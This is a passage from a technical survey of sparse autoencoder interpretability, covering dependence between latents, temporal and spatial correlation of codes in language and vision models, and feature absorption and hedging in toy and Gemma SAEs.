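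For rare latents, the ratio of observed to expected joint firings is unreliable. If two latents each fire 20 times in a million tokens, chance predicts 0.0004 joint firings, so a single coincidence gives a ratio of 2,500. It is even harder to show that two latents fire together less often than chance, because zero joint firings is surprising only if chance predicts several. Chance would predict 5 joint firings for these two latents in 12.5 billion tokens, but for two latents that each fire on 0.39% of tokens, about 330,000 tokens would be enough. Many of the pairs that never fire together in a wide SAE are therefore uninformative.

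### Graphs from billions of pairs

The number of pairs is also a problem. An SAE with 131,072 latents has 8.6 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of independent pairs would produce about 430 million false links.

*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 workshop paper, tackles this problem and the problem of indirect links together. Its method first screens for candidate pairs based on when latents are active, then runs a regression for each latent, and finally calibrates the results against resampled data without real dependence. The regression, called nodewise LASSO, predicts one latent's value from those of its candidates by minimising, over the sampled tokens,

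Σ (zᵢ − Σⱼ wⱼzⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The penalty sets most of the weights wⱼ to zero, and the latents with nonzero weights become the neighbours of latent i in the graph. In the two-topic example, suppose a third latent fires on every token of the first topic. The best prediction of i then uses only this topic latent and gives j a weight of zero. If the SAE has no such latent, or screening removes it, j gets a positive weight and the graph contains a misleading link between i and j.

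*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* applies the method to Gemma Scope SAEs on two collections of text: FineWeb, a set of web pages, and WMDP-bio, which covers biology relevant to dangerous knowledge. The resulting graphs have few links, remain stable under resampling and divide into groups, many of which contain latents with related meanings. Some of the structure appears in both collections and some in only one, as we would expect if shared context causes part of it. Neither the similarity of decoder directions nor the raw correlation between latents explains the graphs well.

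A forum post, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, describes a similar procedure in more detail, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents for layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B and text from FineWeb. The procedure links two latents only if each is selected as a predictor in the other's regression. It is repeated on 30 random samples and, for comparison, on 30 versions in which each latent's values are shuffled separately.

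| Link appears in at least | Links in real data | Links expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 3 samples | 31,429 | 110 |
| 5 samples | 15,165 | 1 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

About 96% of the links that appear at least once could be due to chance, compared with only 3.5% of those that appear at least twice. The 302 links found in every sample connect 227 latents. Many of these latents fire on common grammatical patterns, such as possessive pronouns or forms of "has been". Many of the smallest groups consist of near-duplicate latents with very similar directions.

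Shuffling each latent separately destroys all dependence between latents, including any that comes from shared context or variation in L0. Beating this null model therefore shows that two latents are dependent, but not that the link is direct. Only the regression provides evidence of a direct link. *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* proves that this method recovers the correct graph for normally distributed data if the graph is sparse enough, but SAE codes are mostly zeros and never negative, so the proof doesn't cover them.

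In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used mutual information to build a different kind of graph. They wanted groups of related latents to help identify which concepts separate preferred from rejected answers in a training dataset. They trained a BatchTopK SAE with about 65,000 latents and k = 128, computed the mutual information between the firing indicators of each pair, and divided it by √(HᵢHⱼ), where Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the entropies of the two indicators. Dividing by this term stops common latents from dominating, since their higher entropy allows higher mutual information. They kept the top 1% of pairs and used the Leiden algorithm to find densely linked groups in the graph. Dropping groups of fewer than four latents left 814 clusters.

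Keeping the top 1% of pairs always produces about 21 million links, even if every latent is independent and the scores differ only by chance. The clusters can be useful for sorting latents by topic, but the number of clusters is little evidence of how much dependence there is. Mutual information also has no sign, so a link may mean that two latents fire together less often than chance. Most links between rare latents will mean that they fire together more often than chance, because rare latents that fire together less often than chance have very little mutual information.

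### Does joint firing predict the side effects of steering?

If latents were separate controls, researchers could change one without disturbing the others. They attempt this by steering, which adds a latent's direction to an activation, but steering often has side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether these effects can be predicted before steering, using 300 latents in each of four language models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

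Duan added each latent's direction at the last token of various texts and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how similar the direction of the change in the model's output is across texts. Collateral is the number of latents in a later layer whose values change by more than 0.05. Duan then tried to predict both from several kinds of statistics about the latent. The joint-firing statistics summarise how many other latents fire alongside it and how evenly its joint firings are spread among them. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and measured values for latents left out of the fitting.

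| Statistics used | Stability: GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma | Collateral: GPT-2, Pythia, Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Joint firing | 0.03, 0.16, 0.13 | 0.20, 0.19, 0.11 |
| Geometry of the latent's weights | 0.52, 0.39, 0.29 | 0.51, 0.09, 0.33 |
| Direct effect on output tokens | 0.33, 0.43, 0.38 | 0.06, 0.59, −0.04 |
| All statistics except activation strength | 0.55, 0.59, 0.40 | 0.56, 0.61, 0.38 |

Joint firing is a weak predictor of stability in these three models, though Llama is a partial exception. After Duan removed the part of stability explained by the size of the steering effect and related factors, the remainder had a correlation of 0.21 with joint firing and 0.15 with geometry. With an SAE four times as wide, the correlations were 0.28 for joint firing and 0.11 for geometry.

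To a first approximation, the effect of a small steering step on a later latent depends on the direction the researcher adds and on how sensitive the latent is to movement in that direction. This helps explain the weak results. Two latents that fire together because of a shared topic may have unrelated directions, in which case steering one need not affect the other.

The study does not rule out a stronger relationship. Duan counted joint firings on the last token of 2,048 short texts, and the GPT-2 latents fired on only about 18 of them on average, which is very little data for estimating links with thousands of other latents. The statistics also don't correct for chance, so a latent can appear to have many partners just because some dense latents fire almost everywhere. Most importantly, they count a latent's partners without identifying them. A more direct test would steer a latent and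 check whether its partners change more than other latents with the same firing rates.

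## Are the codes of neighbouring tokens or image patches independent?

Claim B is that codes are i.i.d. across inputs. Whether it holds depends partly on how researchers choose the inputs. If they draw each token by picking a document at random and then a random position in it, the codes are i.i.d. whatever the text is like, because every draw follows the same rule and no draw affects another. If they instead keep all the tokens of a document, neighbouring tokens share a topic, an author and often a sentence, so Claim B becomes an assumption about language that can be wrong.

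Training pipelines differ in whether they keep neighbouring tokens together. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on single tokens in shuffled order, but their own variant on unbroken runs of 256 tokens. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) loaded tokens in adjacent pairs and shuffled the pairs. Even when training uses shuffled tokens, researchers later apply the SAE to whole documents, where the codes come in sequence.

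### Two ways for the claim to fail

Independence and identical distribution are separate properties, and a latent's firing can have either one without the other. Suppose 1% of documents are in French, and a latent fires on every token in them and nowhere else. Its firing is identically distributed across positions, because the rate is 1% at each one. But it is not independent, because whether the latent fires on one token determines whether it fires on every other token in the document. Suppose another latent fires independently on each token, with probability 2% for the first 100 tokens of every document and 0.5% for later ones. Its firing is not identically distributed, because the rate depends on position.

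The codes of tokens in real text are probably neither independent nor identically distributed. Shared context makes them dependent. Their distribution also changes with position, because the first activation in a document contains no information about what the document is about, so features that need context can appear only later.

If a latent's firing rate changes with position, pooling all positions can easily make neighbouring tokens seem to influence each other when they don't. For example, in documents of 200 tokens, the coin-flip latent fires on 1.25% of all tokens but on about 1.7% of tokens that directly follow a firing, because most firings occur early, where the rate is higher.

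Statisticians call a sequence stationary if the distribution of a run of tokens doesn't depend on where the run starts. The French latent is stationary even though it is as dependent as possible, so evidence against stationarity doesn't measure how much neighbouring tokens depend on each other, though it does refute claim B.

### Activations in language models

Lubana and colleagues made three measurements on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using text from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, papers, books and code.

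The first is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which activations vary. They took the activations at position t in many documents, scaled them to length 1, and averaged the squared cosine similarity over all pairs x and x′:

dimension at position t = 1 / average of cos²(x, x′)

If each activation points along one of k orthogonal directions, chosen at random, two activations point in the same direction with probability 1/k, and the formula gives a dimension of k. In both models, the dimension rose steadily with position.

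For comparison, Lubana and colleagues built a stationary surrogate by shuffling the positions within each document. Every position then holds a random token from its document, so all positions have the same distribution. The measured dimension was nearly constant in the surrogate, so the estimator itself does not produce a rise. However, the shuffled tokens still come from one document and share its context. The comparison is therefore good evidence that activations are not identically distributed, but it doesn't test independence.

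Lubana and colleagues also read the rise as a sign that later activations contain more concepts, which would conflict with a fixed L0. The measure can't show this, because it reflects how activations vary across documents, not how many concepts each one contains. The dimension would be 1,000 if every activation contained one feature out of 1,000 orthogonal ones, but only 1 if every activation contained the same 50 features at the same strengths. The rise may only mean that documents resemble each other more at the start than later on. Plotting the average L0 of a JumpReLU SAE against position would test this more directly.

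The same word's activations can change with its position in the text. In an experiment that Lubana and colleagues repeated, nine random words occupy the squares of a 3 × 3 grid, and the model reads a list of words produced by a 500-step random walk between neighbouring squares. Once the model has read enough of the list, the two main directions of variation in its activations reproduce the layout of the grid. The first activations can't contain this layout, because the first words don't provide enough information to determine it.

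The second measurement is autocorrelation, here the cosine similarity between a token's activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity at a given distance, or lag, differed noticeably between positions. The surrogate for this measurement replaces each similarity with the average for its lag over all positions, which removes all variation with position, including random variation. Even a stationary sequence would vary more across positions than its surrogate in a finite sample, so this is weaker evidence than the dimension result. The similarities are also hard to interpret as dependence, because if all activations share a large component, two tokens from unrelated documents will be similar too.

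In the third measurement, Lubana and colleagues approximated each token's activation as closely as possible with a combination of the previous w activations, then calculated how much of the variance across documents these combinations captured. With a context of 500 tokens, the share reached 80%.

Much of this could arise without any shared context. Gemma's activations have 2,304 entries, so 500 vectors in random directions span a subspace that contains, on average, 500/2,304, or 22%, of the variance of an unrelated activation. That figure assumes the variance is spread equally over all directions. If a few hundred directions hold most of the variance, 500 tokens from a different document could also explain most of it. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline next to their result but do not say how they computed it.

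The combination's 500 weights are also chosen using the current activation, so the fit is not a prediction. In a more restricted test, Lubana and colleagues trained a small attention module to reconstruct Gemma's activations from earlier ones. It explained 29% of the variance in stories, 33% in code and 40% in web text, even though it could use the current activation to select earlier ones. Context clearly accounts for a substantial part of an activation, but 80% is probably an overestimate.

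### From activations to latents

All three results concern activations. An SAE computes each code from one activation, so independent activations would give independent codes. But dependent activations can also give independent codes, because the encoder may discard the part that neighbouring activations share, for instance if that part is too weak to make any latent fire.

SAEs appear to lose some of this structure. Lubana and colleagues split the activations for each story into a slowly changing part and a quickly changing part of about equal energy, then compared each part with the SAE codes. Their score is 1 when both give the same pattern of similarities between tokens and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 against the slow part and 0.54 against the fast part. SAE codes also only partially reproduced the layout of the word grid.

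Bhalla and colleagues joined a passage from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and a passage from the Bhagavad Gita into one text, then plotted the most active latents of a standard SAE along it. The latents changed at almost every token, and the two changes of subject were hard to see in the plot.

These codes could still be dependent, since two codes may differ in most of their latents and share a few. Luo and colleagues therefore examined latents one at a time. They trained BatchTopK SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents and an average of 20 active per token. Let uᵢ(t) be the component of the activation at token t along the direction of latent i, and let ūᵢ be its average over all tokens. The persistence of the latent at lag τ is

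Rᵢ(τ) = (average of uᵢ(t + τ) when i fires at t − ūᵢ) / (average of uᵢ(t) when i fires at t − ūᵢ)

A value of 1 means that τ tokens after a latent fires, the activation is as strongly aligned with the latent as it was when the latent fired, and 0 means that the alignment has returned to its average.

As a control, Luo and colleagues spliced together sentences from different documents, never placing two from the same document next to each other. This leaves each sentence intact but removes the wider context. Persistence was high at lag 1 in both natural and spliced text. It then fell much more slowly in natural documents and was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest lag they tested, whereas in spliced text it reached roughly zero well before that.

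They fitted a power law to the decline, with persistence at lag τ proportional to 1/τ^β. The exponent β was about 0.32 for natural documents and between 0.87 and 0.92 for spliced ones. Under these fits, persistence at lag 512 is 14% of its value at lag 1 in natural text and less than 0.5% in spliced text. Position can't explain the difference, since spliced text also has early and late tokens. Most of the long-range persistence must therefore come from context shared across a whole document.

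The method provides only limited evidence about claim B. It excludes latents that fired fewer than 256 times, so its results describe the more common ones. It also measures alignment rather than firing. Alignment can stay high even when the latent does not fire, either because another latent with an overlapping direction is active or because the feature is still present but too weak to pass the threshold. A direct test would compare how often a latent fires τ tokens after an earlier firing with how often it fires overall.

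### Do past latents help to reconstruct the present?

If the current code left out something that earlier codes contain, adding the earlier codes should improve the reconstruction. Luo and colleagues tested this by adding the latents from τ tokens earlier to the current reconstruction, with one fitted weight wᵢ per latent:

x̂(t) + Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ(t − τ)dᵢ

They fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured the reduction in squared error on 100 others.

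| Model and SAE | Error removed at lag 1 | Error removed at a longer lag | Latents with a positive weight at lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% (lag 32) | 76% |
| Pythia, Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% (lag 32) | 91% |
| Gemma, BatchTopK | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 80% |
| Gemma, Matryoshka | about 0.40% | about 0.02% (lag 16) | 82% |

The error did not fall when the earlier latents came from spliced text instead of the true context, so the gains from true context are real. They are small, however, because the BatchTopK SAEs already explain 94% of the variance for Pythia and 73% for Gemma. Past latents recover about 0.05% of the total variance in Pythia and 0.1% in Gemma.

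These small gains don't show that neighbouring codes are nearly independent. The experiment measures what past latents add once the current activation is available, while claim B concerns how much information one code carries about the next. The SAE encodes the current activation, which already contains whatever the model has carried forward from earlier tokens, so past latents may add little even if neighbouring codes are strongly related. Similarly, yesterday's temperature is strongly related to today's but adds little once today's has been measured.

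The result suggests that encoding tokens separately adds little reconstruction error. The mostly positive weights indicate that SAEs slightly underestimate persistent features, perhaps because these features often fall just below the threshold. The test is also limited because it uses one lag at a time and lets each latent contribute only along its own direction.

### Image patches

Vision models offer a cleaner comparison, because patches have neighbours in two dimensions and researchers can shuffle them without breaking up sentences. Mencattini and colleagues studied DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. They compared how much of the variance in a patch's activation is explained by its neighbours on the grid and by an equal number of random patches from the same image. Using sets of equal size avoids the main problem with the 80% figure for language, which is that any large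 set of vectors explains a lot of variance by chance.

Neighbouring patches explained more variance than random patches from the same image, whether distance counted only steps along rows and columns or also allowed diagonal steps. The random patches already share the image's lighting, scene and subject, so the extra variance explained must come from location.

This control isolates the effect of being close together, but the patches it compares aren't independent. Two random patches from a photograph of a beach are dependent because both come from a beach. Measuring all the dependence between patches would require a comparison with patches from other images.

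Mencattini and colleagues also found that nearby patches were more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last. We would expect this in the first layers, since adjacent parts of a photograph look alike. The same pattern in the final layer is more informative, because by then the network has repeatedly mixed information from the whole image.

Patches at different positions are not identically distributed either. When Mencattini and colleagues averaged the activations at each grid position over many images and projected the averages onto their main directions of variation, the result resembled the grid. If all positions had the same distribution, these averages would differ only by noise. The network may represent position itself, and photographs also tend to have similar layouts, such as sky at the top.

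For SAE codes, the evidence comes from comparing how quickly latents and outlined objects vary across the grid of patches in photographs. The latents of all four types of standard SAE had too little slow variation and too much fast variation, so they switched on and off between neighbouring patches more often than the outlined objects would require. Similarly, SAE codes for stories were found to follow the fast part of the activations. The extra switching is not necessarily a fault, because DINOv2 may also represent edges and small textures that the outlines leave out.

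The controls in these studies remove different things, so a gap between real and control data has a different meaning in each.

| Control | Preserves | Removes | A gap indicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions reordered within each document (Lubana and colleagues) | The document's tokens and their shared context | Order and position | Change with position |
| Similarities averaged for each lag (Lubana and colleagues) | Average similarity at each lag | Variation with position, including noise | Change with position, or noise |
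| Sentences from different documents (Luo and colleagues) | Sentences and position | Document context | Dependence beyond the sentence |
| Random patches from the same image (Mencattini and colleagues) | Image content | Location on the grid | Dependence due to proximity |
| Tokens or patches from unrelated documents or images | The overall pool | All dependence between inputs | Any dependence |

### How much is a run of tokens worth?

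Because tokens are dependent, we learn less about a latent from a million consecutive tokens than from a million independent ones. To see how much less, suppose that a latent fires at rate p at every position, and that its firings at two tokens τ apart have correlation ρ(τ). We estimate p by the share of n tokens on which the latent fires.

The variance of the number of firings is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of tokens. Each of the n tokens paired with itself contributes p(1 − p). For each lag τ there are n − τ pairs, counted twice, and each contributes p(1 − p)ρ(τ). Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the estimate:

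(p(1 − p)/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − τ/n)ρ(τ)]

The sum runs over lags from 1 to n − 1. For independent tokens the bracket is 1, so dividing n by the bracket gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would give an equally precise estimate. When n is much larger than the lags at which correlation matters, this is

n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρ(τ))

If the correlation shrinks by a factor of r with each token of distance, so that ρ(τ) = r^τ, the correlations add up to r/(1 − r) and the formula becomes n(1 − r)/(1 + r). For r = 0.8 (an illustrative value, not a measured one), this is n/9, so a million consecutive tokens are equivalent to about 111,000 independent ones. If the latent fires on 0.39% of tokens, the standard deviation of its count per million tokens is then 187, three times the 62 expected under independence.

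Slow decay can matter more than strong correlation between neighbours. The persistence that Luo and colleagues measured follows a power law, which decays much more slowly than 0.8^τ. Suppose the correlation between a latent's firings is only 0.1 at lag 1, declines with their exponent of 0.32 within documents of 1,024 tokens, and is zero between documents. The bracket is then about 20, and a million tokens are equivalent to about 49,000 independent ones. This is fewer than in the first example, although neighbouring tokens are far less correlated. This number is also only an illustration, because the exponent describes alignment, not firing. In the extreme case of the French latent, the effective sample size is the number of documents.

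Shuffling the tokens doesn't recover the lost information, because the number of firings in a million tokens from 1,000 documents and the uncertainty in that number are the same in any order. Getting more information from a million tokens requires taking fewer tokens from each of more documents.

Shuffling does change what each training batch contains. Luo and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, with about 2,048 tokens per step, but sampled them in three ways. If we again assume a correlation of 0.8^τ and treat the units of each batch as independent, the three kinds of batch have very different effective sample sizes for estimating a firing rate.

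| Unit of sampling | Units per batch | Equivalent independent tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Adjacent pairs | 1,024 | 1,138 |
| Runs of 256 tokens | 8 | 232 |

Training steps with the same number of tokens can therefore contain different amounts of information. Training on long runs of neighbouring tokens makes each step noisier, although the total information from the same documents is unchanged over the whole of training.

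Persistence also affects tests of claim A. Suppose two latents are independent of each other, but each tends to stay active for several tokens. They will fire together no more often on average, but their joint firings will come in bursts. With the numbers from the uniform model, each pair fires together about 15 times in a million tokens, with a standard deviation of 3.9. If each latent's firings have an autocorrelation of 0.8^τ at a lag of τ tokens, the pair's joint firings have an autocorrelation of about 0.64^τ, and the standard deviation rises to about 8.3. A count of 40 is then only three standard deviations above average, and many of the 134 million pairs will reach it by chance.

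A control that shuffles each latent's values token by token breaks up these bursts and makes the chance counts look too regular. Researchers can preserve the bursts by instead pairing one latent's values in each document with the other latent's values in a different document of the same length.

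## What does an autoencoder learn when the true features are correlated?

Latents in trained SAEs depend on one another, but this doesn't show that the SAE learned the wrong latents. Nobody knows a real network's true features, so researchers look for errors in SAEs trained on artificial data, where they control which features occur together. They mostly find two kinds. In absorption, a general latent doesn't activate where a more specific one does. In hedging, a latent includes part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

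### Absorption

Suppose a specific feature occurs only on inputs that also contain a more general one. For example, any input with the word "short" also has a word that starts with S. An SAE with a separate latent for each feature must activate both on "short". It can use fewer latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the "starts with S" latent off for that word. The reconstruction stays the same, but L0 across these two latents falls from 2 to 1. If both features have strength 1 and their directions are orthogonal unit vectors, the L1 penalty also falls, from 2 to √2. In a TopK SAE, merging the directions frees one of the k active latents for another feature.

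Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained an SAE with four latents on four orthogonal features. One feature was present on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. When all four fired independently, the SAE learned them perfectly. They then made one of the rare features fire only when the common one did, without changing its overall rate. The rare feature's latent now combined both directions, and the common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rare feature was present. The SAE still learned the other two features perfectly.

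The error is easy to miss because the general latent still has the right decoder direction, but its encoder now subtracts the specific feature. The specific latent has a correct encoder, but its decoder direction contains both features.

Absorption also turns a positive dependence between features into a negative one between their latents. In this experiment, the two features fire together on 5% of inputs, four times the 1.25% expected if they were independent. Their latents fire on 20% and 5% of inputs, so they would fire together on 1% if they were independent, but they never do. If two latents in a real SAE fire together less often than expected by chance, one possible reason is that one of the underlying features implies the other.

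Under a weak L1 penalty, merging lowers the loss only if the hierarchy is nearly strict. Suppose the specific feature occurs without the general one on a share e of its inputs. On those inputs, the merged latent leaves a squared error of at least 1/2. On the rest, it reduces the penalty by λ(2 − √2). If we ignore shrinkage, full merging lowers the loss only if e is below about 1.2λ. If e is zero, any positive penalty is enough.

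The pattern is more complicated when the features vary in strength. A merged latent adds its two directions in a fixed ratio, so when the general feature is stronger than this ratio allows, the general latent makes up the difference. It then fires weakly instead of staying inactive, and its value no longer measures the general feature's strength.

### First letters in Gemma

To look for absorption in a real model, Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect that letter from the activation at the word's token. In each Gemma Scope SAE, they then found the latent whose encoder weights best matched each probe. These latents identified first letters less well than the probes did in every SAE. In SAEs with a low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many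 words. They missed fewer words in SAEs with a high L0, but fired on more wrong ones.

In one SAE for layer 3, a latent fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the first latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than doing the same to any other latent. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before setting it to zero, so the "short" latent carries the information that this token starts with S.

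Chanin and colleagues report absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. But first-letter features are unusually prone to absorption, because a token always determines its first letter and a large SAE has many latents for particular tokens. A single word seldom determines a topic or sentiment so strictly, so we can't infer from these results how common absorption is for other features.

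A general latent can also split without absorption. In another Gemma Scope SAE, one latent fires on tokens starting with a capital L and another on tokens starting with a lowercase l. Both are easy to interpret and have no arbitrary exceptions.

### Composed latents

An SAE with spare latents can also merge features that are not hierarchically related. In a 2024 essay, Demian Till argued that SAEs may create features to increase sparsity. An SAE might learn a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle", like the optional third latent in the description-length example.

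A composed latent lowers the average L0 by the fraction of inputs on which both features occur. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, the reduction is 0.0001 when the two are independent and 0.005 when they occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts.

A latent for a missing feature usually lowers the loss more than a composed latent does, because it reduces reconstruction error and not just the penalty. But the features still missing from a large SAE may be extremely rare. With λ = 0.01 and the L1 penalty, a composed latent for a pair of features that occur together on 0.5% of inputs lowers the loss as much as a new latent for a feature that occurs on about three in 100,000 inputs. An SAE may therefore learn composed latents for common pairs while rarer features still have no latent.

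### Deriving hedging

Reconstruction error alone is enough to cause hedging, with no sparsity penalty. Take two features with orthogonal directions f₁ and f₂ of unit length, each with strength 1 when present. The SAE has a single latent, which fires with value 1 exactly when feature 1 is present. Its reconstruction is then c + d on inputs with feature 1 and c on all others, where c is the decoder's constant vector and d is the latent's direction, here of any length. The squared error is lowest when each reconstruction equals the average activation of its group:

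c = P(2 | not 1) · f₂

c + d = f₁ + P(2 | 1) · f₂

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

d = f₁ + δf₂, where δ = P(2 | 1) − P(2 | not 1)

The constant vector includes the average amount of feature 2 on inputs without feature 1. The latent includes δ, the change in that average when feature 1 is present. If the features are independent, δ is zero and the latent is correct. Otherwise, the mixed latent reconstructs better than the correct one because it partly predicts feature 2. It removes a fraction φ² of the error due to feature 2, where φ is the phi correlation between the two features.

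In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with one latent on data of this kind. Feature 1 was present on 25% of inputs in every case.

| Relation | Feature 2 when 1 is present | Feature 2 when 1 is absent | δ | Result of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Correct latent, and a constant vector containing 0.2 of f₂ |
| Hierarchical | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Latent contains f₂, at about a quarter of the amount of f₁ |
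| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Latent contains some f₂ under a weak L1 penalty, none under a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Latent contains a negative amount of f₂ |

In the hierarchical case, the result is slightly above 0.2 because the trained encoder also responds to feature 2, so the latent fires more strongly when both features are present. For an SAE whose encoder and decoder share one direction, the best ratio is √5 − 2, or about 0.24.

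A stronger sparsity penalty helps only when the correlation is positive. In that case, a latent whose encoder contains some f₂ can fire when feature 2 occurs alone, which increases the penalty. Chanin and colleagues report that the latent was mixed at an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and correct at 0.1. A stronger penalty doesn't help in the other two cases because mixing in f₂ causes no extra firing. In the hierarchical case, feature 2 never occurs alone, and in the negative case, the mixture makes the latent fire less often, if anything.

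The derivation doesn't fully agree with the result for the strong penalty. It assumes that the latent fires only with feature 1 but still gives a decoder with 0.1 of f₂. An L1 penalty shrinks the latent's contribution without changing its best direction, so either the remaining f₂ component was too small to notice or training stopped short of the optimum.

With a second latent, the SAE recovered both features perfectly under both the positive and the negative correlation, even at the weak penalty. Feature 2 had its own latent, so feature 1's latent no longer had to predict any of it. But when the features are hierarchical, widening the SAE from one latent to two replaces one error, hedging, with another, absorption.

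### Hedging in language models

Chanin and colleagues reasoned that if latents hedge, giving a missing feature its own latent should remove that feature from the existing latents. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, then continued training two versions of each, one with 64 added latents and one without. They measured how much the original latents' directions differed between the two versions along the directions of the new latents, and subtracted the same measure for 64 random directions.

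The result was far above zero in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents. It fell as width increased but was still positive at 65,536, the largest width tested. It was higher for BatchTopK SAEs than for SAEs with an L1 penalty, which fits the toy-model result that an L1 penalty can discourage positive hedging.

Random directions are a weak control, however, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and both old and new latents probably tend to point in those directions. If so, even unrelated changes in the old latents would line up with the new latents more than with random directions. Projecting the changes onto latents from a different SAE would be a fairer test.

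More convincing evidence comes from a single example, in which Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fires on "rel", an HTML attribute used in these and other links. Under hedging, we would expect a general latent to change this way when a more specific one is added.

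Hedging adds specific features to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts them, so the two can cancel. Matryoshka SAEs make this possible because they are also trained to reconstruct every input from a small first part of the dictionary alone. This discourages absorption, but the small part acts as a narrow SAE, so hedging occurs there. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, Chanin and colleagues got a nearly perfect SAE by weighting the small part's loss by 0.25. When the specific features occurred at different rates, no single weight worked for all three.

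In Gemma, Matryoshka SAEs with intermediate weights beat both standard SAEs and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmark scores. One of these was targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether removing a few latents harms the probe for one class without harming the probes for other classes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) later advised against using this score, partly because it fell at some settings as SAEs were trained for longer. The gains on the other scores are therefore better evidence.

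### When L0 is wrong

Even an SAE with a latent for every feature can hedge if it can't activate enough latents at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made data with five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features perfectly.

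They then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features each gained a component of the fifth, but none of one another. When the correlations were negative, this component was negative too. As with a missing latent, the SAE has to leave a feature out on some inputs, and the latents that do fire can reduce the error by including as much of that feature as their firing predicts. The four features serve as a control because they were uncorrelated with one another, and the SAE did not mix them even though its L0 was too low.

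A larger experiment used 50 features with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. The SAE again recovered the features exactly when its L0 was 11. When its L0 was 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for common features were the most affected. This mixed SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true features had 4.88 at the same L0, so training favours the wrong dictionary. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0, and at low L0 such a plot would rank the correct SAE below the mixed one.

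At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixed, but many were still correct. When an SAE can activate more latents than there are features present, it can use mixed directions and correct the resulting errors with the extra latents. In the extreme case where all latents can be active with values of either sign, any set of directions that spans the space can reconstruct the input perfectly, so the true directions no longer have a lower loss than the others.

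To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project activations onto every latent's direction. If the latents each match one feature and are nearly orthogonal, an activation should have almost no component along the inactive ones, whereas latents that mix features overlap with many inputs. They rank the projections by size and use the one at a chosen rank, well below the latents that should be active, as their score. In the toy data, this score was lowest at the true L0.

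They applied this score to SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The score rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks, where a classifier can use only a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The agreement between the two measures is good evidence against a very low L0, but not for a single correct value. In Gemma, the score stayed low over a wide range of L0 values above 200. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others seemed more mixed. In the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues, latents were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in Gemma's earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, though those SAEs were a different type. The best L0 probably differs between features.

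### Correlation among 16,384 features

Toy models with a few features can exaggerate an effect that is minor in practice. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench, an artificial dataset built from a Gaussian copula and feature trees, allows a test at a larger scale. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their firing rates follow a Zipf curve from 40% down to 0.05%, and a child feature fires more strongly when its parent does. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the network has features.

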